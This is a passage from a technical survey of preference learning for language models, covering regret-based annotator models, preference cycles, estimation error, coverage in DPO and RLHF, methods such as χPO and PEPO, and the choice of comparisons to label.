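Even a single annotator can depart from the assumed model, by judging something other than the reward of what they see. Knox and colleagues study choices between segments, short stretches of behaviour like the robot clips in early preference learning. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring a segment depends on the sum of its rewards. They propose that it depends instead on regret, the amount by which a segment's decisions fall short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

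regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V*(end)),

where V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from state s onwards.

In the earlier grid world, each step before the goal has a reward of −1. One segment takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that annotators prefer each segment half the time. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that annotators prefer the first segment 98% of the time.

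Knox and colleagues prove that if choices follow regret, with or without noise, unlimited comparisons of all segments of a given length determine a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the optimal actions in each state are the ones in segments that no other segment beats. If choices follow summed reward instead, this guarantee fails when choices are error-free or tasks vary in length, as in the earlier gamble and grid world examples. It also fails for one-step segments when the discount factor is unknown, because choices between single rewards don't depend on how the annotator discounts later ones.

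To test whether regret or summed reward better describes how people choose, researchers taught online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards expressed in dollars, and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The average log loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the worker's actual choice. Among pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward, workers tended to prefer the segment that left the vehicle better placed than it started.

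When training data were scarce, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often, but with larger training sets, rewards from both models always did. This is good evidence that people consider more than summed reward in such a game, though neither model predicts individual choices well.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if annotators choose by regret but the developer assumes they choose by summed reward, the fitted reward approximates the optimal advantage. This is how much each action changes the expected total reward compared with acting optimally. In the grid world, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, so the fitted values don't show the true reward of −1 per step.

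If the fit is exact, treating it as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and an agent can find them by taking the highest-scoring action in each state without planning ahead. But if errors in the fit give slightly positive scores to the steps of a loop, an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum of scores will go round it forever, whereas one that takes the highest-scoring action in each state may not.

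For complete responses to a single prompt, the two assumptions agree. The regrets of A, B and C in the original example are 0, 1 and 2, so their differences match the reward gaps. The assumptions can disagree in a conversation, where a clarifying question may have little immediate reward but lead to a better answer later. Developers usually train the model to maximise the score of each reply separately. This ignores later replies if the score is a reward, but an advantage already accounts for them, so the usual practice makes sense if the score is an advantage.

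### Preferences that form a cycle

Sometimes no assignment of rewards matches the majority preference on every pair of responses. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A-B-C, a third B-C-A and a third C-A-B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A scalar reward would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible.

Each annotator here is consistent, and the cycle comes only from pooling their preferences. Individuals can produce cycles too, as Zhang and colleagues note, though ranking models usually treat these as noise. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the pooled fit gives A, B and C the same reward, and ideal DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) shows that an optimal policy can exist even when no reward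 expresses the preferences, so objectives that need no reward remain available.

### Is one reward still a useful summary?

A developer may know that the single reward is false and fit it anyway, because there is usually only one model to release and Borda count is a long-established voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count's neglect of strong preferences can be a benefit, because catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous. There is also some support for fitting a single reward in the opinion data, where the single DPO policy came within three percentage points of the policies trained on the true groups in every country.

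But the summary is poor where groups want opposite things. A single DPO policy did barely better than chance for the two opposed personalities. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that every group is served equally well. Chidambaram and colleagues also trained a single policy to limit the largest loss of expected reward that any inferred group suffers compared with its own best policy. On the opinion data, this policy's largest loss was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

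A pooled reward can reasonably be used to predict how this mix of annotators would vote on pairs like those in the dataset. It is a much less reliable measure of how good a response is for people on average, and with a small β, narrow majorities change the policy as if they were strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that, because pooling acts as a voting rule, annotators who understand it may gain by misreporting their preferences.

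To find out how much they lose by ignoring differences between annotators, developers could record which annotator made each choice and sometimes ask for a favourite among three options. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, even minimal information about annotators can improve the policy, and feedback from every type of user on the same material is enough to learn the policy that maximises average reward.

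## How estimation error falls with the number of comparisons

If, as before, a single Bradley–Terry reward generates every choice, the remaining error in the fitted reward is random and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The rate depends on the size of the reward gaps and the number of features the reward model uses. Which responses annotators compared largely determines how much the error harms the policy.

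### What one comparison is worth

Statisticians measure the value of an observation by its Fisher information, which indicates how sharply the likelihood peaks around the true value. Let p be the probability that annotators prefer the better of two responses. If the assumed gap rises slightly, the log probability of a vote for the better response rises at rate 1 − p, and that of a vote for the worse one falls at rate p. The Fisher information is the variance of this slope across votes:

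p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

After n comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). In the earlier case where A won 73 of 100 comparisons, the standard error is 0.23, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.55 to 1.44.

| True gap | Better response wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
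|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 952 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | about 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 2.2 million |

Wide gaps are hard to measure because they can be estimated only from the rate of minority votes, which is about seven in a thousand at a gap of 5. For wide gaps, p(1 − p) is close to e^(−gap), so each additional unit of gap multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 2.7.

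However, a developer may not need to know a wide gap precisely. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response with probability p, the same rate at which annotators choose it. By the earlier approximation, an error of e in the gap lowers the regularised value by about p(1 − p)e²/2. Since e² averages 1/(n p(1 − p)), the p(1 − p) factors cancel and the expected shortfall is about 1/(2n) for any gap, once n is large enough for minority votes to appear.

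The cancellation fails if the reference policy strongly favours the worse response. If the gap is 5 and the reference policy gives the better response only 0.67% of the time, the optimal policy gives each response half the time. The optimal policy is then very sensitive to the gap, and the expected shortfall is about 19/n.

### Rewards with many features

Fitting a reward model means estimating many quantities at once. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses the linear reward η · φ(x, y), with d known features φ and unknown weights η. For each comparison, let z be the difference between the two responses' features. If the fitted weights are wrong by v, the estimated difference in reward between the two responses is wrong by v · z.

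The data covariance Σ is the average of the matrix zzᵀ over all records. It defines the error norm

‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv),

which is the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps across the compared pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, maximum likelihood achieves

‖v‖_Σ ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)],

where C is a constant and γ is a lower limit on the information in a comparison. The mean squared error of the gaps therefore falls in proportion to d/n. If every comparison carries the information of a gap of 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 takes about 509 comparisons per feature. That is 391,000 comparisons for the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2 and 4.2 million for a model with 8,192 features.

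For writing style, 5,000 judgements sufficed for Ziegler's team, fewer than these figures suggest. A policy can improve a great deal without every gap being accurate to 0.1, and the effective number of features may be much smaller than d. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie close to a low-dimensional surface.

The bound also grows exponentially as gaps widen. Zhu and colleagues set γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L limits the length of the feature list and B the length of the weight list. This is p(1 − p) at a gap of LB, and the proof uses it for every comparison, including those with narrower gaps. When LB is 5, 1/γ is about 150, as in the table, but the bound contains 1/γ², which is about 22,600.

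Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call the exponential dependence on the reward range R an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. The number of comparisons in their bound grows with e^(4R), which is 485 million for R = 5. Such bounds show how error changes with n or d, but nobody could use them to set an annotation budget.

The average error can also be small even when the error in one direction is large. Suppose a reward has two features, accuracy and length. Of 1,000 comparisons, 990 are between responses that differ by one unit of accuracy, and ten are between responses that differ by one unit of length. If each comparison carries information 0.197, the standard error is 0.07 for the accuracy weight and 0.71 for the length weight. The root-mean-square gap error on the dataset is only 0.10, because so few of the pairs differ in length.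 If a policy learns to give very long responses, its estimated reward depends on the poorly estimated length weight.

When each response has its own score instead of shared features, Σ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. The error norm is then zero for any shift in the scores that the comparisons don't determine. To keep the bound valid in these cases, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ and a matching penalty to the bound.

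Annotators sometimes rank K responses at once. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the pairs as if they were separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate still converges to the right weights, but maximum likelihood on the whole ranking has lower variance when the dataset is large.

### The coverage coefficient

A reward model's accuracy on the dataset guarantees little about a policy that gives different responses. The coverage coefficient measures the mismatch. When the compared responses come from the reference policy, Huang and colleagues define the coefficient of a policy π as

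C(π) = the average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over responses y drawn from π.

The coefficient equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as π shifts towards responses that are rare in the data. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. A policy that always gives A has a coefficient of 2, while one that always gives C has a coefficient of 100. Of 10,000 comparisons of responses drawn from this reference policy, only about 200 would compare C with A or B.

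The coefficient enters through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

error in a policy's expected reward ≤ √(C(π) × mean squared reward error on the reference policy's responses).

If the mean squared error is 0.01, the estimated reward of always giving A is wrong by at most 0.14, but the estimate for always giving C could be wrong by as much as 1. This happens when the error is 1 on C and zero elsewhere, which gives a mean squared error of exactly 0.01.

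It therefore matters which policies the dataset has to cover. A guarantee based on single-policy coverage uses only the coefficient of the good policy that the result is compared with, which here is 2 for always giving A. A guarantee based on all-policy coverage uses the largest coefficient of any policy that training might produce, which here is 100. For a language model, this largest coefficient is enormous because most possible responses are extremely improbable under the reference policy.

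### Why offline DPO needs broader coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs broad coverage, while RLHF needs less. They measure coverage by the largest ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) instead of the average. Their bound on DPO's shortfall in regularised value is proportional to the largest ratio over all policies, times the square root of the mean squared reward error. The RLHF bound uses the largest ratio only over policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

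The second stage of RLHF limits the divergence. The reference policy has a divergence of zero, so a policy with a higher fitted regularised value than the reference policy must gain at least β × KL in fitted reward. If fitted rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the gain is at most 2R′, so the divergence is at most 2R′/β. RLHF can enforce this limit because, unlike offline DPO, it samples from the policy during training.

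Song and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example of three responses, the third of which the reference policy never gives. A DPO policy can slightly underestimate the rewards of the first two and give the leftover probability to the third. If β = 1 and both implicit rewards are 0.1 too low, the policy gives the third response 9.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the same error raises this to 63%. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases, so the regularised value is minus infinity.

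As in Xu's toy case, the divergence is infinite only because the reference probability is exactly zero. If the first two responses are equally good and the reference policy produces the third with probability one in a million, the divergence at β = 1 is only about 1.0. This is still a failure, because a small error on well-covered responses has moved a lot of probability to a response that the data contain no information about.

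The proof also makes different assumptions about the two methods. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same way if its reward model gave the third response an unbounded score. They rule this out by assuming bounded rewards, citing the common practice of clipping and normalising them. They make no such assumption for DPO, but they show that discarding every policy with a divergence above 2R′/β would give it the same guarantee. The separation therefore depends on whether a method controls the divergence on the policy's own responses, not on whether it has a separate reward model.

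The weaker requirement can still be hard to meet. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the divergence is 20, which permits a policy that always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in 485 million attempts. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot achieve a meaningful guarantee from single-policy coverage.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is estimated from the current policy's responses, which need no annotation. The table shows results on summarising forum posts, with GPT-4 judging the summaries.

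| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO. The experiment supports the claim that offline DPO controls the divergence poorly, but it does not show that missing coverage caused the lower win rates.

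Shared features can make up for missing responses. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, restated here with A, B and C, the features place B exactly halfway between A and C, and annotators compare only B with C. A linear reward that puts B one unit above C, as the comparisons imply, must also put A one unit above B. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO then correctly raises A's probability from 0.333 to 0.665 and lowers those of both compared responses. In a linear model, the dataset has to cover the relevant feature differences but need not contain every response, though the quality of the extrapolation depends on the features.

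### Choosing on the pessimistic estimate

When coverage is uneven, the highest fitted reward is often a bad overestimate. Suppose the fitted rewards of A and C are 1.0 and 1.4 relative to B, with margins of error of 0.1 and 1.0. Choosing the highest estimate selects C, but a pessimistic method first subtracts the margins, which leaves 0.9 for A and 0.4 for C, and so selects A.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. It finds all the weights that are plausible given the data, computes each policy's pessimistic value (its value under the least favourable of those weights), and picks the policy whose pessimistic value is highest. If the true weights are in the plausible set, the chosen policy's true reward is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy. The best policy's true reward can exceed its pessimistic value by at most twice its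 margin of error. The chosen policy's true reward therefore falls short of the best policy's by at most that amount, regardless of errors about other policies, so pessimism needs only single-policy coverage.

Without pessimism, more data may not help. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest maximum-likelihood reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every dataset size above one. The pessimistic choice's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n. Their algorithm is hard to apply to a neural network because the plausible set is difficult to compute, but they regard InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a rough substitute.

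Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to limit how much a policy exploits reward error. The penalty depends on the logarithm of π/π_ref, while the reward error a policy can exploit depends on the ratio itself. In the example where response C has a reference probability of 0.01, a policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of 4.6 but a coverage coefficient C(π) of 100. They propose penalising the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. Since C(π) equals 1 plus twice this divergence, the penalty discourages poor coverage directly.

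Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref),

and it clips the resulting reward gaps to a fixed range. The extra term makes large ratios expensive. If rewards span a range of 2 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to e^20, or 485 million, times as probable as before. Under χPO's penalty the limit is roughly 1 + 2/0.1 = 21 times.

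In the original example, with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, χPO's ideal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18, compared with 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 for DPO. The new formula still recovers reward gaps of 1 and 1, but the policy's log ratios alone no longer do. If the developer's goal is to maximise the KL-regularised value, χPO's policy falls 0.07 short of the maximum even with unlimited data, because it stays closer to the reference policy.

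Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall in expected reward is at most proportional to

√(C(π*) × log(size of the policy class) / n),

where π* here is any policy with which one chooses to compare the result. The guarantee addresses over-optimisation, in which the true quality of responses falls while the fitted reward keeps rising. At least part of that problem must then come from the training method instead of from missing information in the data. They also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO, the popular remedy for displacement, does not give a comparable guarantee unless the policy class is convex, which classes of neural networks are not.

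The result requires that the compared responses come from the reference policy and that the policy class contain χPO's ideal policy. The best β depends on C(π*), which is unknown. When β is chosen without knowing C(π*), the bound contains C(π*)² instead of C(π*).

### When the source of the responses is unknown

Many datasets violate the first condition. In UltraFeedback, a pool of models that includes GPT-4 wrote the responses, and a developer training a smaller model has no access to those models' probabilities. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) replaces those probabilities with disagreement between models.

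Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a separate policy on each, using a version of the DPO loss that yields slightly smaller inferred gaps between winners and losers. It combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives each response, then rescaling these minimums to add up to 1. Suppose one policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. Leaving aside a correction that puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common level, the minimums are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.10, and the combined policy is (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). The second policy's higher probability for C has no effect because the minimum for C comes from the first policy.

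It is infeasible to compute the policies' minimum probability for every possible text, but the system can draw a response from one policy and accept it with probability equal to the minimum for that response divided by that policy's probability for it. In the example, the system accepts 80% of draws. It accepts fewer as the policies disagree more.

Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on single-policy coverage and does not require knowing where the responses came from. The number of comparisons it requires grows with e^R, compared with e^(4R) for χPO, and they cite a conjecture that some exponential dependence is unavoidable offline. But the proof covers only the tabular case, in which every prompt and response has its own parameters, and the number of comparisons also grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. With ten prompts and a hundred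 responses each, that factor is 100,000. They leave open whether a DPO-like method can achieve the same guarantee for general policy classes.

The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, and the model with the lowest validation loss was not the best one. PEPO's win rate stayed level once L was large enough. The table gives each method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at its best point in training.

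| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These runs combined the policies token by token, a faster approximation that the theorem does not cover. PEPO also has to run all L policies to generate a response. Raising L too far made the 7B models perform worse because each policy then learned from too little data.

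### Whether DPO's error falls faster

Some published rates seem to favour DPO. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare RLHF with a linear reward of d_R features and DPO with a policy whose log probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from normalisation. They measure the shortfall in expected reward, without the KL penalty, relative to the best possible policy. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for coverage, they find

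- RLHF: √(d_R/n) + regularisation bias;
- DPO: d_P/(βn) + regularisation bias.

The bias arises because both methods maximise the regularised value, while this test measures only expected reward. It is at most about β times the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy.

With β fixed, 100 times as many comparisons reduce DPO's first term by a factor of 100 and RLHF's by a factor of only 10, but DPO's bias doesn't change. To reduce the total error, β must shrink as n grows, and a smaller β makes the first term larger. To make the two terms easy to compare, the table uses d_P = 100 and constants that make the bias equal β.

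| Comparisons | β | d_P/(βn) | Bias | Total for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If β is chosen optimally for each dataset size, a hundred times as much data reduces the total error tenfold, as a √(1/n) rate would. Nika and colleagues note that the best β is proportional to √(d_P/n), which gives DPO an error of order √(d_P/n).

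If the developer values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, β can stay fixed, the regularised value is the right measure, and the 1/n rate is genuine. RLHF can achieve it too. With adequate coverage, the variance of the reward error falls as d/n, so by the earlier bound the shortfall in regularised value falls as d/(βn). Zhao and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an online form of RLHF that collects comparisons in two stages. In the notation used here, a shortfall of ε takes a number of comparisons of order

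max(D²/β², 1/(βε)),

multiplied by a measure of the size of the reward class, where D is the coverage coefficient of the reference policy. They also prove, for the related problem in which the learner observes noisy rewards directly, that no method can improve on the 1/(βε) part when ε is small.

The fast rate begins only when ε is below about β/D². With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.025 for D = 2 but 0.00001 for D = 100, which is far more precision than practical use requires. Barla and colleagues' guarantee for PEPO is likewise the smaller of a 1/√n bound and a 1/(βn) bound. Either kind of method can therefore have either rate, depending on the regime.

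Another, simpler reason to doubt that DPO learns faster is that the two methods return the same policy, and so have the same error, under the conditions given earlier. Any difference between their rates under those conditions must come from the analysis.

The numbers of features can differ, and Nika and colleagues expect RLHF to have the advantage when d_R is much smaller than d_P. They also suggest that RLHF does better when n is below the number of features, as is common for language models. But their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall cannot exceed 1. When n is below d, a bound of √(d/n) is greater than 1, at least if its constant is 1 or more, so it cannot show which method is better.

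If no linear reward matches the true one, RLHF's bound gains a constant term that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra term can shrink with β, provided its policy class still comes close to the optimal policy.

### The shape of the loss

With limited data, the choice of loss function also affects the learned policy. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) bounds the KL divergence between a target policy and the learned one, and this bound gets worse as the loss becomes flatter. When the loss is flat, a policy can be far from the best fit and still have almost the lowest possible loss.

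The curvature of DPO's logistic loss at an implicit reward gap g is σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), the same expression as the Fisher information, so it approaches zero as the gap widens. A squared loss such as IPO's has constant curvature.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the logistic and squared losses by training a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise forum posts, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. The summaries improved at a similar rate at first. With the logistic loss, their quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss the improvement lasted. By the end, the difference in log ratios had reached about 73 in the logistic runs. With β = 0.1, this is an implicit reward gap of 7.3, where the curvature is only 0.00066. The squared runs ended with a difference of about 4.7 and a measured curvature of 2.

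A gap of 7.3 implies that annotators would choose the rejected summary about once in 1,500 comparisons, but real annotators disagree far more often. The logistic runs had therefore stopped estimating the reward and were fitting individual labels, which is the separation problem again. The squared loss avoids this because its target for the gap is finite.

This makes the squared loss safer for long training runs, but it does not make the comparisons more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote on a one-sided pair carries little information about the gap with either loss. The squared loss gets its better bound partly by targeting a different quantity, the win rate, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that the preference model behind it is less realistic. Much of the squared loss's advantage in summarisation came from holding up after step 2,000, so a developer who could tell when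 to stop might have lost little by using the logistic loss.

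## Which comparisons to collect

A developer with a fixed annotation budget can choose which responses annotators compare. A comparison carries less Fisher information as the reward gap between the two responses widens, so this choice can change the number of labels needed by a factor of several.

### Measuring a wide gap in smaller steps

Suppose a developer has N labels to measure a reward gap of 6 between two responses. If annotators compare the two directly, the variance of the estimated gap is about 405/N, because the worse response wins only about once in 400 comparisons. If a third response lies halfway between them, the developer can instead use N/2 labels to compare it with each of the two. Each gap of 3 is then estimated with a variance of about 44/N, and the variance of their sum is about 89/N. Comparing through the third response therefore takes less than a quarter of the labels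 that direct comparison needs for the same precision.

For a gap of 2, direct comparison has a variance of 9.5/N, while two steps of 1 have a combined variance of 20.3/N. The smaller steps raise the information per label from 0.105 to 0.197, but this isn't enough to make up for halving the labels on each step and then adding their variances. With k equal steps, the variance of the estimate of a gap g is k²(2 + e^(g/k) + e^(−g/k))/N. The table gives this variance multiplied by N.

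| Gap | Direct | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 | 20.3 | 40.1 |
| 4 | 56.6 | 38.1 | 54.5 |
| 6 | 405 | 89 | 86 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | 602 | 271 |

Two steps become better than one once the gap reaches about 3.3. For very wide gaps, the best step size is about 2.4, at which the better response wins 92% of the time.

*Reviving The Classics* (2025) compares an uninformative pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is. To apply the idea, a developer needs suitable intermediate responses and rough reward estimates, perhaps from a reward model fitted to a first batch of labels.

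### The best pairs depend on the goal

When a reward model uses shared features, a comparison can also provide information about responses that nobody compared. Suppose the reward has one feature with a true weight of 1, and let z be the difference in that feature between two responses. The information about the weight is z²p(1 − p), which is 0.42 for z = 2 but only 0.09 for z = 6. Near-ties are also poor choices, with information of only 0.01 at z = 0.2. For example, two responses that barely differ in length reveal little about how much annotators value length.

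With many features, the information becomes a matrix, and the developer has to decide which summary of it to optimise. A D-optimal design maximises its determinant, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any predicted reward gap. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) criticises earlier designs that use the features but drop the factor p(1 − p). In the one-feature example, such a design would score a comparison with z = 6 nine times as high as one with z = 2, although the first carries about a fifth as much information.

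Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim instead to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.3 ± 0.5 for another. A G-optimal design favours the first pair because its estimate is less precise. Zhao and Jun would spend the next label on the second pair because its interval includes zero, whereas the first pair's interval is entirely above zero, so the developer already knows which response is better. Their design minimises the largest ratio of a gap's standard error to the size of the gap.

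Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels this takes depends on how difficult the dataset is, and that its leading term is close to a lower bound for any method. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that no two compared responses are tied. They also report better accuracy than existing methods on real preference data.

Getting every order right matters less for training a policy, however, because ranking two responses wrongly loses little reward if their rewards differ by only 0.01. In the two-response case from the previous section, the expected shortfall was about the same whatever the gap, so there was no reason to prioritize near-ties. They matter more when a developer wants a reward model that ranks responses finely, for example to choose the best of many samples.

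### Fast training is a different goal

A method can need few labels but many training steps, or the reverse. At the start of DPO training, when all implicit gaps are zero, the average push towards the better response is proportional to p − 0.5. This difference is 0.498 for a gap of 6 and 0.231 for a gap of 1, so pairs with wide gaps move the policy faster, even though their labels reveal less about the size of the gap. In a related result, *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) proves that DPO with a uniform initial policy converges faster if it samples more pairs with large margins that agree with the policy's current ranking.

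The graph of compared responses affects both speed and precision. Earlier, it mattered only whether the graph was connected, because that decides whether the gaps are identifiable. A NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, *The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate of DPO*, considers how well connected it is. The paper proves that gradient descent on the DPO loss converges linearly, which means that each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining error, and that the learned reward gaps converge to the true ones. The bound on the rate depends on three quantities:

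- the algebraic connectivity of the graph, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian and is zero if the graph is disconnected;
- the maximum degree, or the largest number of other responses with which any one response is compared;
- the condition number of the matrix of prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents prompts.

A high maximum degree requires a small learning rate, because a response in many comparisons is updated by all of them at once and can overshoot. When connectivity is low, corrections spread slowly from one part of the graph to another. The condition number is large when the prompts vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model then learns slowly how preferences change along the directions with little variation.

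The table compares four designs for five responses. The last column gives the variance of an estimated reward gap, averaged over all ten pairs of responses, when the rewards are nearly equal and N labels are spread evenly over the compared pairs.

| Design | Algebraic connectivity | Maximum degree | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.38 | 2 | 32/N |
| One response against each of the rest | 1 | 4 | 25.6/N |
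| Ring | 1.38 | 2 | 20/N |
| Every pair | 5 | 4 | 16/N |

Closing the chain into a ring adds only one pair, but it more than triples the connectivity and cuts the variance by over a third. The same designs are good for both speed and precision when the rewards are nearly equal, but work on online sampling shows that the two goals conflict when the rewards are far apart.

### Samplers that speed up online DPO

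Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how sampling affects the number of training steps needed. Their main theorems assume that the policy has a separate score for each response, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training uses exact gradients, as if it had unlimited labels for every pair. They measure error as the difference between the true reward gap and the implicit one.

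If training samples pairs uniformly, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. Shi and colleagues also give a three-response example in which uniform sampling cannot converge faster than linearly, because the logistic loss is flat at wide gaps and errors there produce only weak corrections.

Their sampler compensates by visiting wide gaps more often. Part of the time it draws both responses uniformly. Otherwise it draws one with probability proportional to exp(r̂) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r̂), where r̂ is the current implicit reward. With the right mixture, a pair with an implicit gap g has a total weight proportional to

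2 + e^g + e^(−g) = 1/(p(1 − p)),

where p is the preference rate that the gap implies. This cancels the flatness. One step of the right size then removes the error to first order and leaves a remainder proportional to its square. The resulting bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1), which is quadratic convergence. It guarantees an error below one in a million after 5 steps, compared with 27 under the bound for uniform sampling.

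The sampler's weight is the reciprocal of the information per label. It would weight a pair with a gap of 6 about a hundred times as heavily as a tie, although a label on that pair carries about a hundredth as much information. The advice is sound when preference rates are known exactly, but it wastes labels if each rate has to be estimated from human votes. Shi and colleagues state that they study optimisation, not the number of labels. They prove that, with noisy gradients, the error falls quickly to at most 14 times the noise scale, provided the noise is small enough. Reducing the noise still takes more data.

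In language-model experiments with the same computing budget, a practical version of the sampler improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4% on the Safe-RLHF dataset and 5.4% on another set of prompts.

### Active selection against random selection

Active selection means choosing each batch of comparisons using what the model has learned so far. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps online DPO. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with automated judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5. Their active method first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest implicit reward margins.

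Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate. With a strong reward model as judge, Qwen3-1.7B won 50–60% of comparisons against its starting point under either method. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long with active selection.

Active selection did make one fragile model more stable. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with the Beaver reward model as judge, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because some runs collapsed. Active selection raised the average by 0.1 points. The benefit was much smaller for the other models, and win rates did not rise.

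This is good evidence against that rule, but a weak test of choosing informative pairs. The rule favoured pairs with the largest margins, whose outcomes the model already predicted with confidence. If those predictions are right, their labels add the least information about the reward. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method. The extra computing time would also matter less if the labels came from expensive human experts.

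*ActiveDPO* (2025), which uses the language model's own gradients to choose pairs, reports partly similar results. Selection methods performed more alike on larger models, and the paper predicts the same for very noisy data. Two models trained on the same three subsets of comparisons also gave markedly different results, so a subset chosen for one model may not suit another.

### Exploring responses the policy rarely gives

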